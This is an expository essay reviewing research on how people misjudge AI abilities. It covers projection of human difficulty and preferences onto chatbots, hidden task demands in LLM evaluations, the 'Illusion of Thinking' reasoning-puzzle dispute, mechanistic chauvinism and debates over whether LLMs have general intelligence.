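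Of the two results, the one on overuse is better supported. It also appeared in an earlier sample of 309 people, but the black box didn't lead more people to the best policy in that sample. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that participants had misjudged which set was harder for people, so they ran the experiment again with the sets labelled "grade school" and "high school". Their explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for better decisions comes from 117 people and depends on a change the researchers made after seeing the first results.

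Overusing the AI was also less harmful than underusing it in this experiment. On average, a person following the best policy solves 14.4 of the final 20 problems, compared with 13.2 for someone who always uses the AI and 10.1 for someone who never does.

People allow for an AI's separate strengths, but not enough. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. Two-thirds of them then saw the real scores. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the other people being judged.

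A statistical model with a separate ability for each topic predicted participants' later estimates better than a model with one general ability. But participants expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated than a person's. When an AI did badly, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including two for which their initial estimates had been too low.

This expectation has some basis, because test scores correlate more strongly across LLMs than across people. But in this experiment the real correlations were about the same for the AI systems and the people, and participants could see the scores. Kelly and colleagues call the error a "general intelligence" bias. Someone who makes it will be slow to notice where an AI is unusually good or bad, and this matters more when the AI's abilities are more uneven.

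Kelly and colleagues also found that participants relied on their sense of how they had done when judging another person, but much less when judging an AI. This seems to count against projection, but it is compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux's study, which found that a task's difficulty for humans affected estimates for ChatGPT less than estimates for people. People seem to know that an AI is different from them without knowing in what ways.

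### Mistakes no person would make

People can also project onto machines their sense of what counts as an understandable mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting site ParentData. Dewey compares a parent's question with prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest match. Humans have vetted all the answers, so its mistakes are mostly good answers to the wrong question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on whether to put the seat in the front or the back, or a comparison of baby food brands. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

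The researchers picked five pairs of answers from real conversations. In each pair, two users had asked the same thing in different words, and parents rated the answers as equally useless but one misunderstanding as much more reasonable than the other. Another 905 current or expectant parents then each saw three helpful answers followed by two useless ones. One group saw the reasonable mistakes and the other saw the unreasonable ones.

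Parents who saw the unreasonable mistakes lowered their estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the other group did, and their trust by 75% more. When given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the other group. This last comparison is fragile because it involves only about 6 people in the first group and 15 in the other.

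It's less clear that the parents were reasoning badly. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey was highly accurate overall and that it measures similarity in its own way, so an answer that looks absurd to a person needn't mean the system is bad. But the parents had seen only five answers and didn't know how Dewey worked. They could sensibly suspect that a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food will misunderstand more questions than one that stays on the subject. Showing that they were wrong would require comparing many chatbots and finding that those with stranger mistakes are no less accurate.

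### When a better model gets worse results

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, but users choose what to ask, and they choose partly by what they think a model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measure a model's success on the questions people choose to give it:

success in use = Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

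Here *h* is the share of the user's questions that are *x*, given her beliefs about model *f*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. With a more capable model, *t* is 1 for more questions, but *h* can also shift toward questions the model gets wrong.

One example uses equal numbers of questions on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first.

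| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right | Right |
| Single-variable calculus | Wrong | Wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | Wrong | Right |
| What the user gives it | Arithmetic | All three topics |
| Success in use | 100% | 67% |

Model B can do everything that model A can, and more. The user wrongly assumes that anything that can do the harder calculus can also do the easier kind, which would be a safe assumption about a person.

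A lower success rate doesn't always make model B the worse choice. With 100 questions on each topic, model A gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while model B gives 200 right and 100 wrong. Model B is worse only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, which is true of medical advice but may not be true of a quiz.

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer one question correctly, saw how an LLM had answered another, and revised the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimates, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would lead people to do so, and asked mostly about those.

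The trained model's predictions fit the rule for judging people. It predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour would hardly change people's view of whether an LLM could answer a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer was more likely to. The performance of real LLMs didn't always follow this rule. Llama-2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, solved a puzzle about footballers swapping positions and then failed one with nearly the same wording.

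Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight LLMs on how well their answers matched those beliefs. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For a user who requires 99%, because mistakes would do her serious harm, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. This suggests that larger models mislead cautious users more, but the evidence is weak because the gap is tiny, the beliefs are a model's estimates, and all eight LLMs are now old. The arithmetic of models A and B does not depend on this ranking.

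Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, using a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects that an AI helps with. As the AI improves, a worker who judges its ability correctly spends less effort on each project and completes more projects. A worker who overestimates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range, a better AI lowers total output. A worker who underestimates the AI checks too much, so output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly.

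Overestimating is the more dangerous error in that model, but in the experiment with Morgan, refusing the AI led to larger losses than overusing it. Which error is worse depends on the tasks and the consequences of a mistake, and projection can lead to either one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this may help explain why some experiments find algorithm aversion and others find that people prefer algorithms.

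### Projecting preferences

Many decisions that people might delegate to an AI, such as how much risk to take with savings, have no right answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people expect an AI to share their preferences. In January 2025, 300 participants made nine choices for themselves about gambles, waiting for money, sharing money with strangers and playing strategic games. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus for predictions within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice.

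On average, people expected the AI to choose much as people do. Given 100 tokens to share with a stranger, participants gave away 27 and predicted that the AI would give 32. GPT-4o gave 49. In eight of the nine problems, the average prediction was only 8 to 20% of the way from the average human choice to GPT-4o's. In the ninth, a gamble, participants bet 32 tokens and predicted that the AI would bet more, 36, but GPT-4o bet only 12.

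Participants also expected the AI to resemble them personally. A participant who gave away ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about three and a half more. Participants' generosity also predicted their estimates for a sharing problem they hadn't faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. GPT-4o had only one average choice in each problem, so differences in the AI can't explain why participants' predictions differed.

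In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead. On average, people projected their own tastes onto the AI 0.87 times as strongly as onto other people. People therefore generally assume that others share their tastes, but this assumption misled them more about the AI, because their average predictions about other people were considerably more accurate.

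He and colleagues show that, in theory, a better-aligned AI can leave such people worse off. Suppose a user loses 1 unit of satisfaction if she keeps a default choice. If she delegates to an AI instead, she loses the square of the distance between its choice and the one she wants, but she perceives only half that distance. She will refuse an AI that is 2.1 away, because she expects to lose 1.05², or about 1.1. If the developer reduces the distance to 1.9, she expects to lose only about 0.9, so she delegates and actually loses about 3.6.

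### Whether experience corrects the error

Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call human projection a bias. A user who knows nothing about how an AI works needs some starting point, and human difficulty is a natural one. Judging every task separately would avoid the error, but it might take so long that she missed out on a useful tool. This is a good defence of a first guess, but a weaker defence of still expecting the human pattern after watching the AI fail easy tasks and pass hard ones.

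Feedback corrects some of the error quickly. In the trivia experiment, people who saw no scores expected an AI to get 3 more questions right out of 12 than they had themselves, but expected another person to get only 0.8 more. Those who saw the scores adjusted most within the first four to six sets. After 16 sets, they still expected the more accurate AI systems to get about 0.6 more questions right than equally accurate people, and they hadn't fully learned which topics the AI was good and bad at. By the end of the experiment with 60 practice decisions, estimates for easy and hard problems were unrelated among participants who saw the black box, as they should have been, but still correlated among those who saw Morgan.

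Ordinary use may teach people less. A study by He and colleagues found no evidence that more frequent AI users projected their own preferences less or predicted GPT-4o's choices better. But participants reported their own AI use, and someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails gets little feedback on how it would gamble. Qi and Wang cite more direct evidence from a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them over 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, and afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them time.

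People who overestimate an AI keep using it, so they have more chances to discover their error, but those who give up on it after one absurd mistake see no more of its work. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, never using an AI is therefore always a stable outcome, however good the AI is.

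## Failures that come from the test

Researchers who design a test can assume, just as users do, that a task is as hard for a machine as it is for a person. They may include a step that people do without noticing, such as understanding an instruction or keeping count. If a model fails because of that step, they may conclude that it lacks the ability they meant to measure, a mistake called auxiliary oversight.

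Tests of people and animals have similar problems. In the mirror test for self-recognition, an animal may recognise itself but not care enough about a mark on its body to remove it. A bilingual child may miss a word on a vocabulary test because the word from the other language interferes. A student may fail a calculation in her head that she could do on paper. Millière and Rathkopf describe three sources of such failures in LLMs: a test can demand an extra skill, a model can have too little computation to work out the answer, and one process inside the network can interfere with another.

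### Asking about grammar

An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can test its grammar without asking it anything. They can check whether it gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". They can also show the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and ask which is better English. To answer, the model also has to understand the question and connect its preference to a number.

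In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested models on 735 pairs of sentences, both by asking them questions about grammar and by comparing the probabilities they gave the sentences. The six models ranged from an 80-million-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5 to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave more accurate results. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar can't establish that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. But they included no examples with their questions, and examples might have narrowed the gap.

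This difference in method explains much of another dispute. Dentella and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and found that they were often inaccurate, gave unstable answers and tended to say yes. Jennifer Hu and another group then put the same sentences into pairs and compared the probabilities the models gave them. According to Millière, the models scored at or near the maximum on most constructions. The exception was sentences with one clause in the middle of another, on which people also did little better than chance.

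Dentella and colleagues object that nobody can measure such probabilities in people, and that people judge whether a sentence breaks a rule, not whether it is better than another sentence. The two scores are not interchangeable, but Millière replies that comparing probabilities still reveals whether a model is sensitive to a grammatical feature. Probabilities are better evidence of whether a model has learned a rule, while direct questions are better evidence of whether it would proofread well.

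Infants of six to nine months look at an object when an adult names it, well before they can say the word. If a test's extra demands cause failures, those demands should hurt weak models more than strong ones, much as they hurt young children more than older ones. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested this prediction on 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

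| Ability | Less demanding test | More demanding test | Smaller gap in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies between digits | Choose an answer | Write the answer | Yes |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Choose an answer | Write the answer | No significant effect |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Compute its probability | Ask for the likeliest word | Yes |
| Grammar | Compare probabilities | Ask which sentence is better | Yes, but only just significant |

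In one of the problems that have a tempting wrong answer, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting price for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers, so their size didn't help them here as it did elsewhere. The gap also changed little with size in one family of models, Pythia. Hu and Frank found further support when they tested one model at ten points in its training. The less demanding test revealed progress earlier on both abilities they checked.

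Researchers have to find out by experiment which test is less demanding. Hu and Frank mention a study in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing them, perhaps because its authors had made the wrong options hard to reject. Outside researchers also can't always run the test they want. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users of one of its GPT-3.5 models obtain the probability of any word they chose.

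### The same preparation for people and models

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task so that it makes comparable demands on both. A dispute over nested sentences shows how much this matching can matter.

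The sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red" has a clause about the man inside a statement about the keys. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on sentences like this. At each verb, it compared the probabilities the models gave to the singular and plural forms.

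Without a phrase such as "near the cabinets", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. With the phrase added, they did worse than the 50% expected from guessing when "man" was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural, so the plural nouns must have been misleading GPT-2. The models did better on the outer verb, "are", even though it is further from its subject, so distance alone can't explain the errors. Lakretz and colleagues attributed them to a weakness in processing nested structure.

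The claim "unlike humans" in their title relied on an earlier experiment in Italian, in which people also found the inner verb harder than the outer one but did better than chance. Andrew Lampinen noticed that these people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He repeated the task with two sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, and put a few example sentences before each test sentence.

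*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that, with two examples, the version with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences, while the version with 70 billion beat people on almost every structure. Both improved significantly with eight examples. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and, as Millière reports, found that people were near chance the first few times they saw a difficult structure, even after training.

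Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so the reversal alone doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. But the same models also improved when given eight examples instead of two, which size can't explain. Two examples are also unlikely to have taught the models English verb agreement from scratch, and they contained less information than the instructions people received. This is good evidence against "unlike humans", though it doesn't show that people and models process the sentences in the same way.

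Giving a machine human limits can be informative too. Hu and Levy cite an experiment by Hahn and colleagues, who degraded a language model's memory of the preceding words and found that it then processed complex nested sentences more like people do. Lappin reports Oh and Linzen's (2025) argument that current LLMs surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to large amounts of earlier text.

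### Analogy or counting

In the letter-string dispute, both sides agree that the models of the time did worse when the alphabet was shuffled. Lewis and Mitchell had tried to rule out a simple misunderstanding by asking the models for the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, and the models usually got it right. But many of the puzzles require moving more than one step along the alphabet, and when Webb, Holyoak and Lu let GPT-4 count by writing and running code, it could solve the shuffled puzzles too.

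This is a better defence than pointing out that models count badly, because the code could have failed to help. The model also still has to do most of the analogy itself, by noticing that the last letter moves two places and deciding to do the same to another string. But a program can do more than count, and if the model used it to try out several rules, the improvement would be weaker evidence of what the model could work out on its own.

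Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as incidental if the part of the system that failed is not one of the parts that produce its successes. This criterion is hard to apply here because a model may solve the ordinary puzzle by remembering which letter comes two after C, without counting. The judgment also depends on how analogy is defined. Counting is incidental if analogy means spotting a relation, but keeping track of positions may be part of analogy if it means applying a relation to unfamiliar material.

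In a later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell also changed Webb's digit puzzles. GPT models did worse when the blank was not at the end, while people did not. Counting letters can't explain that drop, although the new layout may be harder for a system that has learned to continue text from its end.

All these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Models that reason at length or run code are now common, so bad counting is a much weaker explanation for failure. A current model that could count through a shuffled alphabet but still failed the puzzles would be better evidence for Lewis and Mitchell's view than the models they tested.

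### Room to work out an answer

An ordinary LLM does a limited amount of computation before each word it writes. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that the transformer, the standard LLM design, cannot solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer immediately. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation and store its results.

The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that an LLM's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because a person can recover from an error given more time but an LLM cannot. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) similarly claims that there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change how LLMs handle nested sentences. Waiting longer does not change a single prediction, but extra time can help reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of steps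 before answering. Muennighoff and colleagues improved a model's results on hard mathematics and science questions by letting it write more of these steps.

Extra computation can help even if the model writes nothing down. Geiping and colleagues built a language model that can repeat an internal stage of processing before it produces a word. Millière and Rathkopf gave it a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the "blank" were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. Only the amount of computation had changed, so the first answer wasn't evidence that the model was unable to solve the problem.

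Nested sentences remained difficult for newer models. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six models on sentences with up to six levels of complexity, each in a plausible and an implausible version. Reasoning models were more accurate, which suggests that extra computation helps. But accuracy fell as complexity rose, and the advantage of plausible sentences grew to more than 25 percentage points. In people, plausibility helped at some levels and hurt at others. The models therefore seem to have relied more on what usually happens in the world as the structure became harder to follow.

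### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that extra reasoning stops helping beyond a certain level of complexity. They gave reasoning models increasingly large versions of four puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models, which included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved small puzzles but failed completely on large ones. As they approached the point of failure, they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much.

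Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with the AI model Claude Opus as his listed co-author. He later described the reply as a joke that contained mistakes, but two of its objections deserve an answer. The first was that the models had run out of room to write their solutions. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the Apple researchers asked for every move. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, the answers have these lengths:

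| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | About 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | About 41,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | About 330,000 |

Claude's limit was 64,000 tokens, so it could not have listed a 15-disc solution however well it reasoned. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that the models were already failing with eight discs, when the full list would have fitted easily. The reasoning before the answer also uses tokens, so the limit could still matter with somewhat fewer discs than the table suggests.

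Lawsen also objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot all cross, yet the Apple researchers counted the models' failures on these puzzles. This was a real error in the test, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

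Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single answer had to be very long, but the models still began to fail at around eight discs. The output limit was therefore not the whole explanation. When the researchers used only solvable river crossings, however, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, because a solvable puzzle of that size needs a boat that holds at least four, and one pair can then ferry the others across, one pair at a time.

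Lawsen also reported that models could write a program to solve the 15-disc puzzle. This avoids the output limit, but it changes the task. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model may have memorized it and still be unable to follow the procedure.

Another possible cause is that small errors accumulate. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, completes 255 moves without a mistake 77% of the time, but 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the model the rule for choosing moves, asking for one move at a time, and choosing each move by a vote among repeated answers. A small OpenAI model then completed the 20-disc puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error.

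That result shows that a model can make every individual move correctly in a puzzle far larger than those on which the Apple researchers saw a collapse. It doesn't show that the model could have found the method or kept itself on track, because the researchers behind the result had done both for it. Whether this counts against *The Illusion of Thinking* depends on whether reasoning includes carrying out a long procedure without mistakes. The Apple study had no human comparison, and many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would probably make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves.

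### Interference inside the network

A network may also contain a working method whose output another process blocks. In small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, memorised answers can still disrupt the results after a general method has formed. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that such a network simply has a fragile ability, and reply that researchers can separate the working method from the process that interferes with it, so the method exists even when it doesn't determine the answer.

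A user may reasonably not care, since she gets the wrong answer either way. A developer has more reason to, because suppressing an interfering process may be easier than teaching a new ability. But the evidence comes from small networks trained on one kind of arithmetic, and it doesn't show how often interference explains the failures of large models.

### When an excuse is testable

When a model fails a test, its defender can blame the instructions for being confusing or, if there were none, blame their absence. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the same danger in explanations of human errors. A linguist can protect a theory of grammar by attributing every inconvenient result to memory or attention. Such explanations need independent evidence, which researchers rarely provide even for people.

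The simplest way to show that a failure comes from the test is to remove the suspected cause and see whether the system then succeeds, as Webb and his colleagues did when they gave GPT-4 a way to count. The help must not supply the ability being tested. A calculator, for example, is fair in a test of analogy but not in a test of arithmetic. One way to check is to give the same help to a system that clearly lacks the ability. If that system also succeeds, success with the help is little evidence of what either system could do.

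The defender should also name the cause before seeing the new result. Suppose a model lacks an ability, but each change to the test has a one-in-five chance of making it pass anyway. A defender who tries five independent changes has a 67% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵), and can then claim that the change that worked removed the real obstacle. Hu and Frank's study is more convincing because they predicted which models extra demands would hurt most, and reported the ability for which the results did not clearly support the prediction.

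Researchers can sometimes look for the cause inside the network, but finding relevant information there doesn't show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it. Researchers therefore need to change the internal activity they think is responsible and see whether the model's answers change as predicted. If suppressing a competing process restores correct answers, interference becomes a much better explanation than a missing ability.

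If a model still fails after an examiner removes the suspected flaw in the test, that should count against the model. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a quirk of the format meant that one failure should lower the examiner's estimate that the model is competent only to about 42%. Suppose she removes the quirk and gives the model new questions, which a competent model would pass 90% of the time and an incompetent one 2% of the time. If the model passes, her estimate should rise to about 97%, and if it fails again, it should fall to about 7%.

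## Successes discounted because the method is not human

People may refuse to count a machine's success on a fair test because of how the machine achieved it, a bias Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. In their account, the chauvinist takes any substantial difference from the human strategy as evidence that the machine's solution lacks generality, however well the machine performs. Their slogan for this attitude is that all cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds. Mechanistic chauvinism differs from anthropofabulation, which exaggerates how well people do a task. A chauvinist may judge human performance accurately and still wrongly demand that a machine do the task the way people do.

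Millière and Rathkopf think a method should be judged by whether it is general and robust. A general method works on cases new to the machine, and a robust one keeps working when irrelevant details change. A system that looks up memorised sums in a giant table can't add, because it has no answer for a sum that isn't in the table. A network that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if people use a different one.

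The method still matters on this view, because knowing how a system works often helps an observer predict where it will fail. The chauvinist treats a difference from the human method as a failure in itself, without considering what errors it might lead to.

### A network that adds with angles

In 2022 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network they had trained does addition modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, much as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers in training.

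The network in effect places each number *a* on a circle, at the angle θₐ = 2π*a*/*p*. It represents this position by the cosine and sine of the angle, and combines two numbers with the standard trigonometric identities:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b

On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The identities give their sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of about 0.87, which puts it at 60°, or two o'clock. The method needs no separate step for passing twelve, because 420° and 60° are the same point on the circle.

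To read off the sum, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c). The right answer scores 1 and the others score less. But with 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3.2° apart, so an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation with several multiples of the angles and adds up the scores, and only the right answer scores 1 every time. When it multiplies the angles by 52, for example, neighbouring numbers are about 166° apart, and an answer that is off by one scores −0.97.

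Hardly anyone adds like this, although a person who moves a clock's hour hand forward does something similar by eye. But the method also works on sums that were not in the training set. A system that relied on a table of the 3,830 or so training sums would have to guess the other 8,900 or so, and would get about one in 113 of those right. The trained network got nearly all of them right. Earlier in training, it had memorised the training sums and failed on most of the rest, so no one could have distinguished the two methods by its score on the training sums.

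The network is seriously limited because it has one input for each number from 0 to 112, so it can't add 200 and 5, or switch to modulo 114, without more training. A child who understands clock arithmetic can do both. That is a good reason to credit the child with a broader ability, and it would be just as good a reason if the network didn't use cosines.

Researchers can rarely describe a large model's methods this completely, so most of the evidence about whether an LLM's method is general has to come from its performance on new problems.

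### The AI effect

In *Machines Who Think* (2004), the historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in AI research. Once researchers solve a problem, people no longer count the solution as evidence of intelligence, so the field is left with whatever it hasn't solved. The idea is commonly expressed as Tesler's theorem: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly said in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they call it just computation.

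Some of this discounting is only relabelling. Engineers now treat reading printed text and recognising speech as ordinary software, and can do so without changing their view of intelligence. By contrast, Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that chess had long stood in for thinking but suddenly mattered less after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It also reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people downgrade such tasks to preserve humanity's distinction.

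But there was also a good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. People had assumed that nothing without general intelligence could play it well. Deep Blue won by searching about 200 million positions a second, and it could do almost nothing else. The chance of winning at chess without general intelligence turned out to be much higher than people had thought, so by Bayes' rule it was reasonable to conclude that chess was a poor test of general intelligence in machines. But it would have been chauvinism to conclude that Deep Blue couldn't really play chess.

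A critic who replaces a test because it is a poor standard should be able to point to something that passes it without having the ability it is meant to measure, and should be willing to apply the new standard to people. Suppose a model passes a medical exam, and a critic replies that real medical understanding requires original discoveries. Most doctors don't make any, so either they lack medical understanding or the critic chose the standard to exclude the machine. It would also help if the critic said in advance what result would be enough.

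The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text, is harder to classify. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports a 2025 study in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. A Scientific American writer says this barely made the news and quotes a friend who thinks people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike.

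He may be right about 1995, but people then may have expected too much of the test. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of it in 2014. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, attribute such passes to superficial conversational tricks and gullible judges. Goostman's result was already a reason to distrust the test years before GPT-4.5 took it. GPT-4.5 may not have passed in the same way, but passing is weaker evidence than people once assumed.

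### What news of AI changes

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether AI progress changes what people consider essential to being human. They listed ten attributes that people might think AI shares, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. They listed another ten that seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love.

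*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes research in which 200 people first rated how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 attributes. They rated humans higher on all 20, even on doing computations, but the gap was much smaller for the attributes humans share with AI. In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than did those who had read about trees.

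Santoro and Monin ran five studies with 5,111 people in total. Some of the later studies tested other explanations, such as participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce the effect.

The researchers had also predicted that people who read about AI would rate logic, language and the other shared attributes as less essential. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report that this didn't happen. They named their finding the "AI effect", but it differs from the one McCorduck described because participants rated what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. Someone can come to see love as more central to human life and still accept that a machine reasons well.

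It is also unclear whether the participants made a mistake. If "essential" means what a human can't do without, news about computers shouldn't affect the ratings. If it means what sets humans apart, the news is relevant, but then the ratings of the shared attributes should have fallen. The results suggest that people respond to AI by valuing what they think it lacks, but are not good evidence that people deny machines' intelligence to protect their own status. The participants also read the articles shortly before ChatGPT made LLMs familiar, and Santoro and Monin ask whether regular users still react this way.

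### The 2026 dispute in Nature

In a February 2026 Nature Comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that current LLMs have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They accused sceptics of anthropocentric bias.

They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no individual person has either, or a humanlike design, because the human brain is only one possible design. Johnson describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They think the leading models have reached the first two levels, and point out that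 few people ever reach the third.

Chen and colleagues argue for relying on behaviour because people judge each other's intelligence this way, without looking inside each other's heads. They also argue that several familiar objections rest on a stricter standard for machines than for people. LLMs need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to learn is no worse than one who took a year. LLMs confidently state falsehoods, but people have false memories too. LLMs mostly wait for a user to give them a task, but an oracle that answered only when asked could still be intelligent.

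Belkin also told Johnson that the topic is emotionally charged because it challenges the idea that humans are uniquely intelligent. This may explain why some people object, but it doesn't show that their objections are wrong.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

Chen and colleagues consider it especially unfair to require a body for intelligence. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

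In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Will Conner replies that the usual argument is that general intelligence requires a system to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not that it requires a human body. Conner says many people who make this argument call some molluscs intelligent. This makes the charge that people hold the objection only against AI much weaker, because the objection would also apply to an animal that couldn't respond to its surroundings.

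Hawking is also a poor example, because he grew up with a working body and became ill as a young man. His case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it can develop without a body. The alien is a better example, but it is imaginary, and readers may assume that it evolved where it had to find food and avoid danger.

If a body matters for learning, systems without one should have trouble with some new problems, especially ones about space and physical objects. In a discussion of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one commenter mentioned the statistician Gary Smith's request for a picture of a possum with its body parts labelled. The models drew a good possum, but the labels pointed to more or less random parts. Another commenter, who works on computer vision, suspected an engineering problem, since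 developers had often trained the image components separately and attached them later, and he expected models to pass within one to three years. If he is right, models will stop failing in this way without being given bodies.

### Approximation

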